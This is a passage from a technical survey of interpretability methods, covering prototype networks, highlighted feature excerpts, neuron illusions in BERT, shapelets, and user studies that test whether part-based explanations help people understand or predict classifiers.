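In one positive film review, "highly entertaining flick" had a similarity of 0.708 and a weight of 0.985, so it contributed about 0.70. "Some great actors playing these characters" contributed about 0.68, and a phrase calling the film a very funny crime comedy contributed only 0.14. A reader given the whole review would have to find these phrases among the plot summary and the cast list.

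In one negative review, the strongest match ProtoLens found was doubtful. It matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" with three sentences by people who had to force themselves to sit through a film, one of whom gave up halfway. But the reviewer had found the film while flipping channels and stayed until the end, which could just as well be a compliment. The prediction was still correct, because other phrases were complaints about cheap special effects and a lack of character development. Readers can easily spot the doubtful match by comparing the phrase with the three sentences.

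ProtoLens encodes only the selected words, so the rest of the document can affect which words are selected but not how well they match a prototype. If it selects only "good" from "not good", the network is misled in the same way as the reader, and the display accurately shows the words that led to the mistake. An ordinary classifier that reads the full text might avoid the mistake, but a display of its most important words might not show how.

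Wei and Zhu tried windows of one to nine words, and five words gave the best accuracy on all five collections they tested. Five words are enough to keep most negations together with the word they negate, which may be part of the reason. Here is the percentage of reviews that each method classified correctly:

| Reviews | Word counts | MPNet | ProSeNet | ProtoLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 87.7 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
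| Amazon | 83.0 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 93.7 |
| Yelp | 90.8 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |
| Hotels | 90.5 | 96.1 | 93.0 | 96.3 |
| Steam (games) | 84.4 | 91.3 | 83.4 | 93.1 |

MPNet, the pretrained language model that ProtoLens builds on, did worse on film reviews than a simple method based on word counts, so a language model could probably have been a stronger competitor. Within ProtoLens, removing the step that pulls prototypes towards real sentences lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, so making the prototypes readable didn't reduce accuracy. Wei and Zhu rely mainly on worked examples like the two above to show the quality of the explanations.

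### Excerpts with highlighted tokens

Large language models have unnamed internal features, such as those learned by a sparse autoencoder. Researchers usually interpret a feature by running a large text collection through the model and finding the tokens on which the feature is most active. They then print each token with some surrounding words and shade the tokens by activation. If the shaded tokens are "Monday", "Friday" and "Tuesday", the feature probably relates to days of the week.

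The shading shows where the feature was active, but not why. A token's activations also depend on other tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, they can depend on any earlier token but not on later ones, so the words printed after a shaded token may help the reader but can't have caused the activation.

The length of the excerpt affects the interpretation. A feature might be active on "bank" only when the text has mentioned a river. If the excerpts show five words before the token and the river came up forty words earlier, the reader will take it for a feature about the word "bank". Longer excerpts would include the river, but also a lot of other material, and a reader looking for what ten of them have in common may well find the wrong thing. To check an excerpt, an analyst can run the model on it alone. If the feature's activation on the token stays the same, the excerpt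 contains enough context to activate the feature, but if it drops, the cause is probably in the text that was cut.

### One neuron, several meanings

The choice of text collection can mislead readers even when they see complete sentences. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. They summarized each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence.

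In the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each group of sentences looks like good evidence for a different interpretation, and a researcher who had used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt that interpretation.

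To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The annotators also judged sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, and found patterns in 82% of them. Random directions look just as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron has a special role.

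Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one collection to the next. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction will resemble each other. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, while another found 0.56.

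Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce across all four. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most are a poor way to find these cases, because they show only the extreme end of its activation and often have other things in common.

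The experiment doesn't measure how often highlighted excerpts mislead people. Each activation represented a whole sentence, so there was no token to highlight, and a highlight might have ruled out some of the false patterns. The experiment also didn't test the features of sparse autoencoders. But readers of highlighted excerpts also usually see only the strongest examples from one collection, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis on several collections, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

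### Words that mattered in a training text

Other methods explain a prediction by retrieving the training texts that influenced it most. Because these methods return whole texts, the reader must guess what made each one influential. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose training-feature attribution, which marks the relevant parts of the retrieved text. In their example, a classifier labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic, and one of the influential training texts is "shut up!". The method highlights the exclamation mark, although most readers would blame the words "shut up".

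One version of the method takes the influence $I$ of a training text $x_i$ with label $y_i$ on the prediction for a new text $z_t$, and calculates how it would change if the words of the training text changed slightly:

$$\nabla_{x_i} I(z_t, x_i, y_i)$$

A large value for a word means that the text's influence depends strongly on it. Other versions combine different measures of influence and word importance. Some also count which words are marked most often across many influential texts, so that the reader gets a short list of words instead of many documents.

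Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the method on a known shortcut. Some film reviews on IMDB contain a rating such as "8/10", and a classifier can use the number instead of the text. They took 100 test reviews that included a rating and replaced each rating with the opposite extreme. The prediction flipped for 38% of the reviews, so the classifier did rely on the ratings. They then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five words that each method ranked highest.

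The best version of training-feature attribution found a number for 99% of the reviews. Highlighting important words in the test review alone found one for 64% or 78%, depending on the technique. However, the six versions of training-feature attribution ranged from 48% to 99%, and only three beat 78%. An analyst who doesn't already know the shortcut can't tell which version to trust.

Another shortcut depends on the overlap between two sentences rather than on any particular word. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Many models predict that it does whenever the two share most of their words. Given "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall", they wrongly predict that the second follows from the first. Highlighting words in the test sentences doesn't reveal this shortcut, because all the words of the second sentence also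 appear in the first. The reader has to see both sentences to notice the overlap.

For this shortcut, the best version had a detection rate of 80.9%, compared with 32.0% for influential training texts without marked words. Most of that gain may come from how the training texts were chosen rather than from the marking. The versions with the highest rates chose training texts by how similar their activations were to those of the test text. When the measure of influence stayed the same, marking words raised the rate to at most 39.5%.

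The method also needs test texts in which the shortcut matters, and collecting them is the hardest step in practice. As a final check, Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend changing the suspected words and seeing whether the prediction changes, as they did with the ratings.

### Shapelets

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as temperatures or heart signals. Ye and Keogh, in *Time Series Shapelets*, proposed in 2009 to classify such series by a short stretch that is typical of one class, which they called a shapelet. To compare a shapelet $s$ of length $l$ with a series $x$, a program slides it along the series, calculates the distance at every position and keeps the smallest:

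$$d(s, x) = \min_{i} \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{l} \left(s_j - x_{i+j-1}\right)^2}$$

The shapelet (3, 1) exactly matches the third and fourth values of the series (0, 0, 3, 1, 0), so its distance to that series is 0. In the series (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), the best window is (1, 1), which differs only in the first value, by 2, so the distance is 2. A rule that assigns every series with a distance below 1 to the first class separates the two. The early versions used such rules as the branching points of a decision tree.

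Shapelets are compared directly with the measurements, so the viewer sees the window that determined the distance and doesn't have to trace a match back through a network's layers or account for receptive fields. *Feature-based time-series analysis* (2017) also says that shapelets ignore the stretches of a series that don't help to distinguish the classes, which makes the rule less sensitive to noise.

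The viewer needs to know how the program measures distance. According to *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time series classifiers, programs normalise the shapelet and each window before comparing them. They subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which removes height and scale. In the small example, the shapelet (3, 1) and the window (1, 0) in the second series both become (1, −1). Both series then have a distance of 0, and the rule no longer works. ACE's stretching similarly hides the difference in size between a pebble and a boulder. Because a normalised shapelet stands for a shape of any size, a viewer who sees a tall peak might wrongly conclude that its height mattered.

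A shapelet can also match anywhere in a series, so a peak at the start counts as much as one at the end. This helps when recordings begin at arbitrary moments, but it discards timing that may have mattered. *Feature-based time-series analysis* describes extensions that combine several shapelets with "and" and "or", for example to require that two shapes both occur.

Finding a good shapelet takes a lot of computation. Ye and Keogh's method considers every sub-sequence of every training series and chooses the one that best splits the classes. *Fast Randomized Model Generation for Shapelet-Based Time Series Classification* (2012) reports that 30 series of 300 measurements have 1,336,530 candidates, which may take a few hours to check. For 50 series of 1,000 measurements, there are almost 25 million, and the search can take days or weeks. Later methods therefore try to avoid checking every candidate,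 for example by selecting some at random. With random selection, though, the shapelet shown to the reader may be one of several that would have worked equally well.

### Heartbeats

Ming and colleagues also applied ProSeNet to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They divided the recordings into single heartbeats, which cardiologists had labelled, and sorted them into five groups. The network learned 23 prototypes from about 87,000 heartbeats. Each prototype was a complete heartbeat from the training data, whereas the network had shortened the reviews.

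On about 21,000 other heartbeats, ProSeNet was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the same kind of network without prototypes. The two networks differ more when the results are averaged across the five groups. On average, ProSeNet found 92.6% of the heartbeats in a group, compared with 89.3% for the other network, but its group assignments were right only 85.0% of the time, compared with 90.0%. It therefore missed fewer abnormal beats but gave more wrong labels.

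Two cardiologists confirmed that these prototypes were meaningful. One shows the long flat line of a dropped beat, and another shows an early contraction followed by a pause. Ming and colleagues did not test whether seeing the prototypes improves a diagnosis. Each heartbeat is part of a longer recording, but the researchers decided where to cut the recording before training. A disturbance that shows only in the rhythm of many beats would not appear in any prototype. The display also doesn't mark which part of the curve within a beat produced the match.

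A prototype learned from several signals at once may be impossible to display. Elhadri and colleagues describe MMPNet, whose prototypes represent patterns over time across several kinds of data. No single stretch of any one signal corresponds to such a prototype, so the network can compare new cases with it but can't display it to people.

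## What people can recognise and predict from parts

People may see at once what a row of patches has in common, yet name it differently and fail to predict what the classifier will do with a new picture. Researchers have tested recognition, naming and prediction separately, and a method that does well on one test can do badly on another.

### Finding the odd one out

Researchers usually use an intruder test to check whether a concept is coherent. Participants see several parts, all but one from the same concept, and pick the one that doesn't belong. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six images at a time. People found the intruder 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with concepts that humans had labelled, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

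Fel and colleagues ran an intruder test with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 lay people. Each question had five crops, so guessing would give 20%. They tested both CRAFT's concepts and the sub-concepts it obtains by splitting a concept at an earlier layer:

| Participants | Concepts | Sub-concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70.2% | 74.8% |
| Lay people | 61.1% | 67.0% |

The gain from splitting is statistically significant only for lay people, and barely so (p = 0.043). About three quarters of each group also said a crop fitted better in the sub-concept, but this is weak evidence, because almost any narrower set containing the crop would seem a better fit.

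These results don't show that ACE's concepts are more coherent than CRAFT's, because CRAFT's intruder always came from another concept of the same class, while Ghorbani and colleagues required only that ACE's intruder be conceptually different from the rest. If four crops show the blade of a chain saw, a crop of a fish would stand out immediately, but a crop chosen to represent the tree trunk would be harder to spot, because it may include a bit of blade and the blade crops may include some wood. ACE also keeps only the segments closest to each cluster's centre, which probably makes its rows more uniform.

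A concept can also pass the test without revealing anything about what a network has learned. Anyone could spot a brown crop among the green ones that CRAFT grouped together for a network with random weights. A low score is more informative because it means people can't see what the parts are supposed to share.

### Agreeing on a name

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether people describe a concept in the same way. Participants saw four segments of one concept next to four random segments from the same class, chose the more meaningful set, and described it in one word. They chose the concept's segments 95.6% of the time. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions were one of the two most common.

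If every question had exactly that split, two people picked at random would use the same word only 36% to 40% of the time.

For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names lead to different predictions about the classifier, because a photograph of a person from behind shows a person but not a face. Even if participants had agreed on a name, they could have been wrong, because the network may respond to something that faces and people tend to have, such as skin colour.

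The participants also saw the photographs that the segments came from, so the 56% applies to parts shown with their surroundings. People might agree less about the segments alone, since even a slight trim can make an object unrecognisable.

### Matching a region to a concept

In another test, people see a new picture with one region highlighted and decide which concept the region belongs to. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used this test in *ConEx* to compare their method with ACE and with MCD, which treats grid cells as parts.

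Unlike ACE, ConEx names each concept before finding its parts in images. It uses a language model to list visible attributes of a class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. It then uses a version of SAM that accepts text to find these attributes in photographs, and drops those that appear too rarely or cover too little of the object.

The study had 58 participants. Each answered 15 questions about five ImageNet classes, with five candidate concepts from the same class to choose from. They also judged whether each candidate was recognisable and described the recognisable ones in one or two words. A program converted these descriptions into vectors and measured how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum:

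| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Together, the last two rows show that people's descriptions distinguished ConEx's concepts better than those of ACE or MCD. With ConEx, descriptions of the same concept were 0.24 more similar than descriptions of different concepts from the same class, compared with only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD. The measure is rough, though, because opposites such as "black" and "white" can have similar word vectors.

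Participants could pick up to three candidates or none. Someone who picked three at random would include the right one 60% of the time, and Elisha and colleagues don't say how they scored multiple picks, so the usual 20% for guessing is not a safe baseline. The ranking of the three methods is more trustworthy than the percentages, since the same rules applied to all of them. It also agrees with the earlier study by Grobrügge and colleagues, in which people matched regions better with ACE than with MCD.

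ConEx had an advantage in this test that has little to do with explaining the classifier. Each concept starts as a name, such as "floppy ears", and contains only regions that another model recognises as fitting that name, so it should be easy to match and describe. ConEx can't propose a concept that has no name, even if the classifier relies on it. People's success at matching the concepts is not evidence that the classifier relies on them, which Elisha and colleagues test separately.

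### Predicting what a classifier will do

A more demanding test is whether parts help people predict the classifier's output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed a benchmark for this and tried it with 1,150 people. Participants first see photographs with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each, and try to work out the classifier's rules. They then see new photographs without explanations and predict the classifier's output, even if they think it will be wrong. An explanation can help only if participants learned something from it that applies to other photographs.

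Participants complete three sessions, and the result is a utility score:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{average accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{average accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means that people did worse with them.

The benchmark has three scenarios. In one, a biased classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves. In another, a classifier sorts leaves using features that untrained people find hard to see. The third uses red foxes and kit foxes to test whether people can understand a classifier's complicated mistakes. Colin and colleagues found that the usefulness of heatmaps varied widely between the scenarios.

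Fel and colleagues later used the benchmark for CRAFT and ACE. Fel and Colin worked on both papers, so some of the people who built CRAFT had also helped design the test. These are the utility scores:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
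| Best of six ordinary heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, a utility score of 1.38 means that people predicted the classifier's output correctly 85% of the time with CRAFT's concepts, compared with 62% without explanations. The concepts eliminated about 60% of their errors. For leaves, accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, which eliminated about 38% of errors. The two scores are hard to compare directly because people who start at 75% can't score above 1.33.

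Parts probably help people most when a classifier is biased. If it relies on snow to recognise wolves, for example, a row of snowy crops makes the rule almost obvious. Even so, CRAFT's concepts alone helped people only slightly more than the best heatmap method. Accuracy rose much more, to 94%, when people also saw where each concept was in the picture. On leaf images, the best heatmap method helped about as much as CRAFT's concepts.

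### Why parts may have made people worse

For the two foxes, people who trained without explanations were right 60% of the time. The figure was 53% with CRAFT's concepts and 47% with ACE's, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw CRAFT's concepts and heatmaps didn't improve with practice, falling from 56% in the first session to 49% in the third. None of the six heatmap methods improved on training without explanations, but one matched it and the other five came closer to it than CRAFT did.

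Fel and colleagues conclude only that this scenario needs more work. One possible reason for the low scores is that the two foxes have nearly the same parts. A row of ears from red foxes may look much like a row from kit foxes, while the classifier relies on small differences or on the amounts of several concepts, which the rows don't show. The rows also consist of crops in which a concept is especially strong, but the classifier probably makes its mistakes on pictures with weak or mixed evidence.

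Neither reason fully explains why people did worse with explanations than without them, since they could have ignored the crops and relied on the photographs and predictions alone. More likely, the crops suggested a plausible rule that was wrong for this classifier. Kit foxes have large ears, so someone who saw rows of ears might decide that large ears mean "kit fox". That rule would help people identify the animal but mislead them whenever the classifier gets the animal wrong.

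The results don't show which explanation is right. Training another group with crops unrelated to the prediction would help. If that group did just as badly, the problem would be distraction rather than anything specific to the concepts.

### Whether matched patches look alike

A part-prototype network's explanations depend on people seeing that the matched patches are alike. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested this for six such networks and ACE, using pictures of birds, cars, cats, dogs, and wild relatives of cats and dogs. Participants compared two explanations at a time and could choose one, both or neither.

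One experiment measured whether a stored patch was acceptable by itself, and another whether matched patches were conceptually similar. For ACE, people compared two segments of the same concept. In a third experiment, people guessed which class the network had chosen:

| Method | Stored patch acceptable | Matched patches similar | Class guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
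| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The instructions to participants defined a good patch as one that shows only relevant, identifying regions of the subject, so the figures for acceptable patches don't measure how well an explanation describes the network. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, an accurate explanation shows snow, and participants would have rejected it.

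The similarity figures are a more serious problem for these networks, because no method reached 50%. The networks learn to separate classes, so a bird's head only has to be closer to the right species' prototype than to those of other species, even if a person sees no resemblance. Davoodi and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they trained TesNet with one prototype for each of seven groups of animals. It was about 88% accurate, although the matched patches looked very dissimilar.

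The display may be part of the problem. Davoodi and colleagues replaced the usual rectangles with outlines around the strongest part of each heatmap, but heatmaps can mark the wrong pixels. If they did, people may have compared regions that the network hadn't matched. The experiment can't separate the effect of poor matches from that of misplaced outlines.

ACE's 30.6% is also surprisingly low compared with the 99% from its own intruder test. The two tests used different networks and pictures, but they also used different numbers of examples. A viewer who sees five segments of a wheel can tell that the colour and size vary while the round shape stays the same, but a viewer who sees only two may notice the differences and miss what they share.

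*HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For ProtoPNet, it was negative in both experiments, but not reliably different from 0. The reported p-values suggest that the two ProtoPNet calculations used only about ten data points each, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

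### Spotting wrong predictions

The main purpose of HIVE is to test whether an explanation helps people decide when to trust a classifier. For each combination of method and task, Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people and showed them explanations without class names, so that knowledge of birds would be of little use. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. These are the shares of predictions they believed:

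| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 72.4% | 67.2% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did best at separating right predictions from wrong ones, with a gap of about 20 percentage points, while ProtoTree's gap was 3 points.

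Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and 800 are correct. With ProtoPNet, people would believe 586 of the correct predictions and 107 of the wrong ones. About 85% of the predictions they believed would be correct, slightly more than the 80% if they believed every prediction. With ProtoTree, the figure would be 81%. With either method, they would also reject more than 200 correct predictions.

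Kim and colleagues conclude that confusion about decision trees didn't cause the poor result for ProtoTree, since participants answered 86.5% of the practice questions about a simple tree correctly. Participants still did no better than chance in another version of the task, where they looked for the first step in the network's decision process that they disagreed with. An obvious possible cause is the mismatch between how people judge similarity and how the network computes it.

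In a second task, people saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and chose the correct one. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM heatmaps, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the network had classified all these pictures correctly. For pictures it had got wrong, people using heatmaps were right 26.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues didn't test the prototype networks on such pictures, so the 54.5% doesn't show that ProtoPNet's patches would help people find the right answer when the network is wrong.

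Participants in the HIVE studies, which also covered heatmaps, seem to have overestimated how much they understood. On a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they learned how well they had done. They still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were 6 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 11 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

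### Guessing the class from numbers

Davoodi and colleagues' participants were far better than HIVE's at guessing the network's choice, reaching 96% accuracy for ProtoPNet. They saw the ten strongest matches for a picture, each with a class number and a confidence score. If seven of the ten belonged to class 41, a person could answer "41" without looking at the patches. HIVE left these scores out, which Davoodi and colleagues criticise because the network uses them.

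Both designs are reasonable, but they measure different things. Davoodi and colleagues' result shows that people can follow how matches add up to a prediction, but not that the patches contributed anything. People might score similarly with the patches blanked out. ProtoPool's 48.8% is consistent with this, since each of its prototypes came with three class numbers instead of one, which makes the matches harder to count.

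Davoodi and colleagues also limited the test to pictures for which the network's prediction stayed the same when they removed all but the ten strongest prototypes from the calculation. For ProtoPNet, most predictions on the bird pictures stayed the same. Soria and colleagues needed an average of 314 prototypes to guarantee a prediction, but this result suggests that a much shorter list is often enough in practice. For ProtoPool, only 12% of predictions stayed the same with ten prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202.

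### How many concepts people can handle

Longer lists may describe a model more completely, but people make more mistakes with them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied this with 125 people and a network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms. Some participants saw a picture with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones they could see. The concepts were words, such as "bed" or "lamp", rather than patches. A program used the ticks to calculate scores for four classes, and participants could use these scores to predict the network's choice. The last column shows how often the class with the highest score was the network's:

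| Concepts listed | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per picture | Highest score matched the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the correct ticks would give the network's class the highest score. Someone whose ticks matched the labels would therefore have scored 100%, so the drop to about 64% comes from mistakes in recognising concepts. People who saw ten whole example pictures per class instead of a list correctly predicted the network's choice 60.0% of the time, and they took less time than any other group.

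Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts in an explanation. This limit is based largely on what people preferred when shown how often explanations of different lengths matched the network. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Recognition did not drop sharply at 32 concepts; it fell by about 11 percentage points between 8 and 16, and by about 4 more between 16 and 32.

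The limit may be lower for rows of patches than for words, because it takes longer to work out what a row of patches has in common than to read the word "lamp". But a patch can show which kind of lamp matters. ACE's 25 clusters per class would be within the limit of 32 but still take a while to study. A sparse autoencoder that uses 16 features for each of 256 patches can easily exceed the limit in a single picture, so a person or a program has to choose which features to show.

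## Parts compared directly with whole examples

A program can show a whole example with a box around one part, so the viewer sees the region that is supposed to matter along with the rest of the example. This also allows a fairly well-controlled experiment in which some people see an example with the box and others see it without.

### Boxes on neighbouring images

In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) explain a prediction by linking a region of the new picture to a region of a similar training picture. For example, when a network labels a leopard "cheetah", they link the leopard's spots to the spots of a cheetah in the training data. ProtoPNet makes similar links but has to be trained to do so, while this method works with an existing classifier.

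The first version of the method uses the grid of activations from the last convolutional layer. An activation map rates how much each cell contributed to the predicted class, and the method takes the highest-rated cell, whose activations are $\omega$. It then searches the 50 nearest training pictures for the cell with the most similar activations:

$$\underset{n,i,j}{\arg\min} \; \lVert \omega - C_{n,i,j} \rVert_2 \quad \text{where} \quad M_{n,i,j} > \frac{\max(M_n)}{\alpha}$$

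Here $C_{n,i,j}$ stands for the activations in row $i$ and column $j$ of neighbour $n$, and $M_{n,i,j}$ for that cell's importance. Kenny and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ to 5, so a cell qualifies only if its importance is more than a fifth of the highest in the same picture. If the highest is 10, a cell with an importance of 1.5 is excluded, however similar it looks. Without this condition, the method might link the leopard's spots to a speckled rock that had no influence on the label "cheetah".

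The second version uses superpixels, so it also works for networks without a convolutional grid. It finds the most important segment of the new picture with LIME, which hides combinations of segments and records how the prediction changes. LIME is too slow to run on 50 neighbours, so for the neighbours the method shows the network one segment at a time and records the score for the class it originally predicted. It then enlarges each segment, keeping its proportions, and compares activations. With ten neighbours, this takes about 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, versus two seconds for the grid version.

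To check that the linked regions matter, Kenny and colleagues covered the important segments in the training pictures and trained the networks further. Accuracy on birds fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller (65.7% compared with 68.4%).

For the user study, the researchers showed 163 people 24 pictures that a network had misclassified, each with its label and one neighbour. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the label was correct. The researchers randomly split the pictures into two sets. One group of participants saw boxes only on the first set, and the other group only on the second.

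Kenny and colleagues report two significant results. In the first, the average rating with boxes was 1.93 for set B and 1.77 for set A (p = 0.03). But both sets had boxes in this comparison, so it shows only that people found the wrong labels in set B more plausible than those in set A. A footnote mentions that set B received higher ratings in general.

The second result does compare the two displays. After the study, the researchers separated out the ambiguous pictures, whose wrong labels people had rated above 2 on average. Set B had four of these, and their average rating rose from 2.83 without the box to 3.04 with it. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which tests only for an increase. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Choosing the pictures afterwards also makes a chance finding more likely. The researchers give no matching result for the three ambiguous pictures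 in set A. A clustering algorithm confirmed the division into ambiguous and clearly wrong labels, but that shows only that the ratings fell into two groups.

If the effect is real, the box made wrong labels seem more correct. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise ethical concerns, but they see the effect as a sign of appropriate calibration. In their example, a network labels a pot pie "lemon". The pie has lemons on it, and the box marks the lemon pulp, so people can see what the network responded to and reasonably judge the label less wrong. That explanation fits the pie, but ratings would also rise if boxes made any half-plausible label more persuasive. The researchers could test this by showing people plausible labels with boxes in the wrong places. If ratings rose for those labels too, it would show that boxes persuade people even when they mark nothing relevant.

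### Matching patch by patch

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compares whole images with patches, both inside the classifier and in the explanation. It starts with a nearest-neighbour classifier that summarises each image in a single list of 2,048 activations from ResNet50, finds the 20 training images with the most similar lists, and predicts the most common label among them.

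Two other classifiers take the 50 nearest pictures and reorder them by comparing patches before the vote. Both divide each picture into 7 by 7 patches. The first, EMD-Corr, uses the earth mover's distance, which treats the importance of each patch as a pile of earth and looks for the cheapest way to move the piles of one picture onto those of the other:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} d_{ij} f_{ij}$$

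The amount moved from patch $i$ to patch $j$, called the flow, is $f_{ij}$, and $d_{ij}$ is the difference between their activations. Suppose each picture has only a beak and a wing, each with an importance of 0.5. The two beaks differ by 0.1 and the two wings by 0.2, while a beak and a wing differ by 0.8 or 0.9. The total difference, weighted by the amounts moved, is 0.15 for moving beak to beak and wing to wing, and 0.85 for moving beak to wing and wing to beak, so the method matches the similar patches. It then keeps only the five pairs with the largest flows and uses them to rank the training pictures.

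The second classifier, CHM-Corr, first uses a separate network to find a counterpart for every patch. It then discards patches it rates as unimportant and adds up the five highest similarities. Both classifiers show the viewer five whole training pictures with boxes around the matched patches. The boxes show the pairs that determined the reordering, but whole-image similarity determines the first selection of 50 pictures, so matching patches can't recover the right species if it isn't among those 50.

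The table gives the percentage of pictures that each classifier labelled correctly:

| Test pictures | ResNet50 | Whole-image neighbours | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.1 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Artworks and other renditions | 36.2 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 37.6 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 25.6 |
| Photographs with a misleading sticker | 55.0 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
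| Birds | 85.8 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 83.3 |

Comparing patches helped a little on unusual pictures and lowered accuracy slightly on birds. The biggest gain over ResNet50 came on photographs with a sticker designed to make the network classify them as toasters, but most of that gain came from using neighbours, and comparing patches added at most 0.6 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced CHM-Corr's automatically chosen patches with patches at five body parts (beak, neck or belly, wing, foot and tail). Accuracy on birds fell from 83.3% to 81.5%, and using 15 body parts did not fully make up the difference. The automatically chosen patches, which could include background, were more useful to this classifier than the body parts a field guide would describe.

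### What the boxes did to people's decisions

In the user study, about 60 people per condition saw a picture, the predicted label, the classifier's confidence and an explanation, and accepted or rejected the label. Half of the labels were wrong. Two further conditions showed the same neighbours as EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr but hid the boxes, which isolates the effect of marking the parts. The last two columns of the table follow from the study's overall accuracy and acceptance rates:

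| Display | Right decisions, ImageNet | Right decisions, birds | Correct bird labels accepted | Wrong bird labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 81.6% | 65.5% | 90% | 59% |
| Whole-image neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% | 96% | 67% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.7% | 64.1% | 93% | 65% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.9% | 67.6% | 85% | 50% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% | 93% | 61% |
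| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.2% | 69.7% | 86% | 47% |

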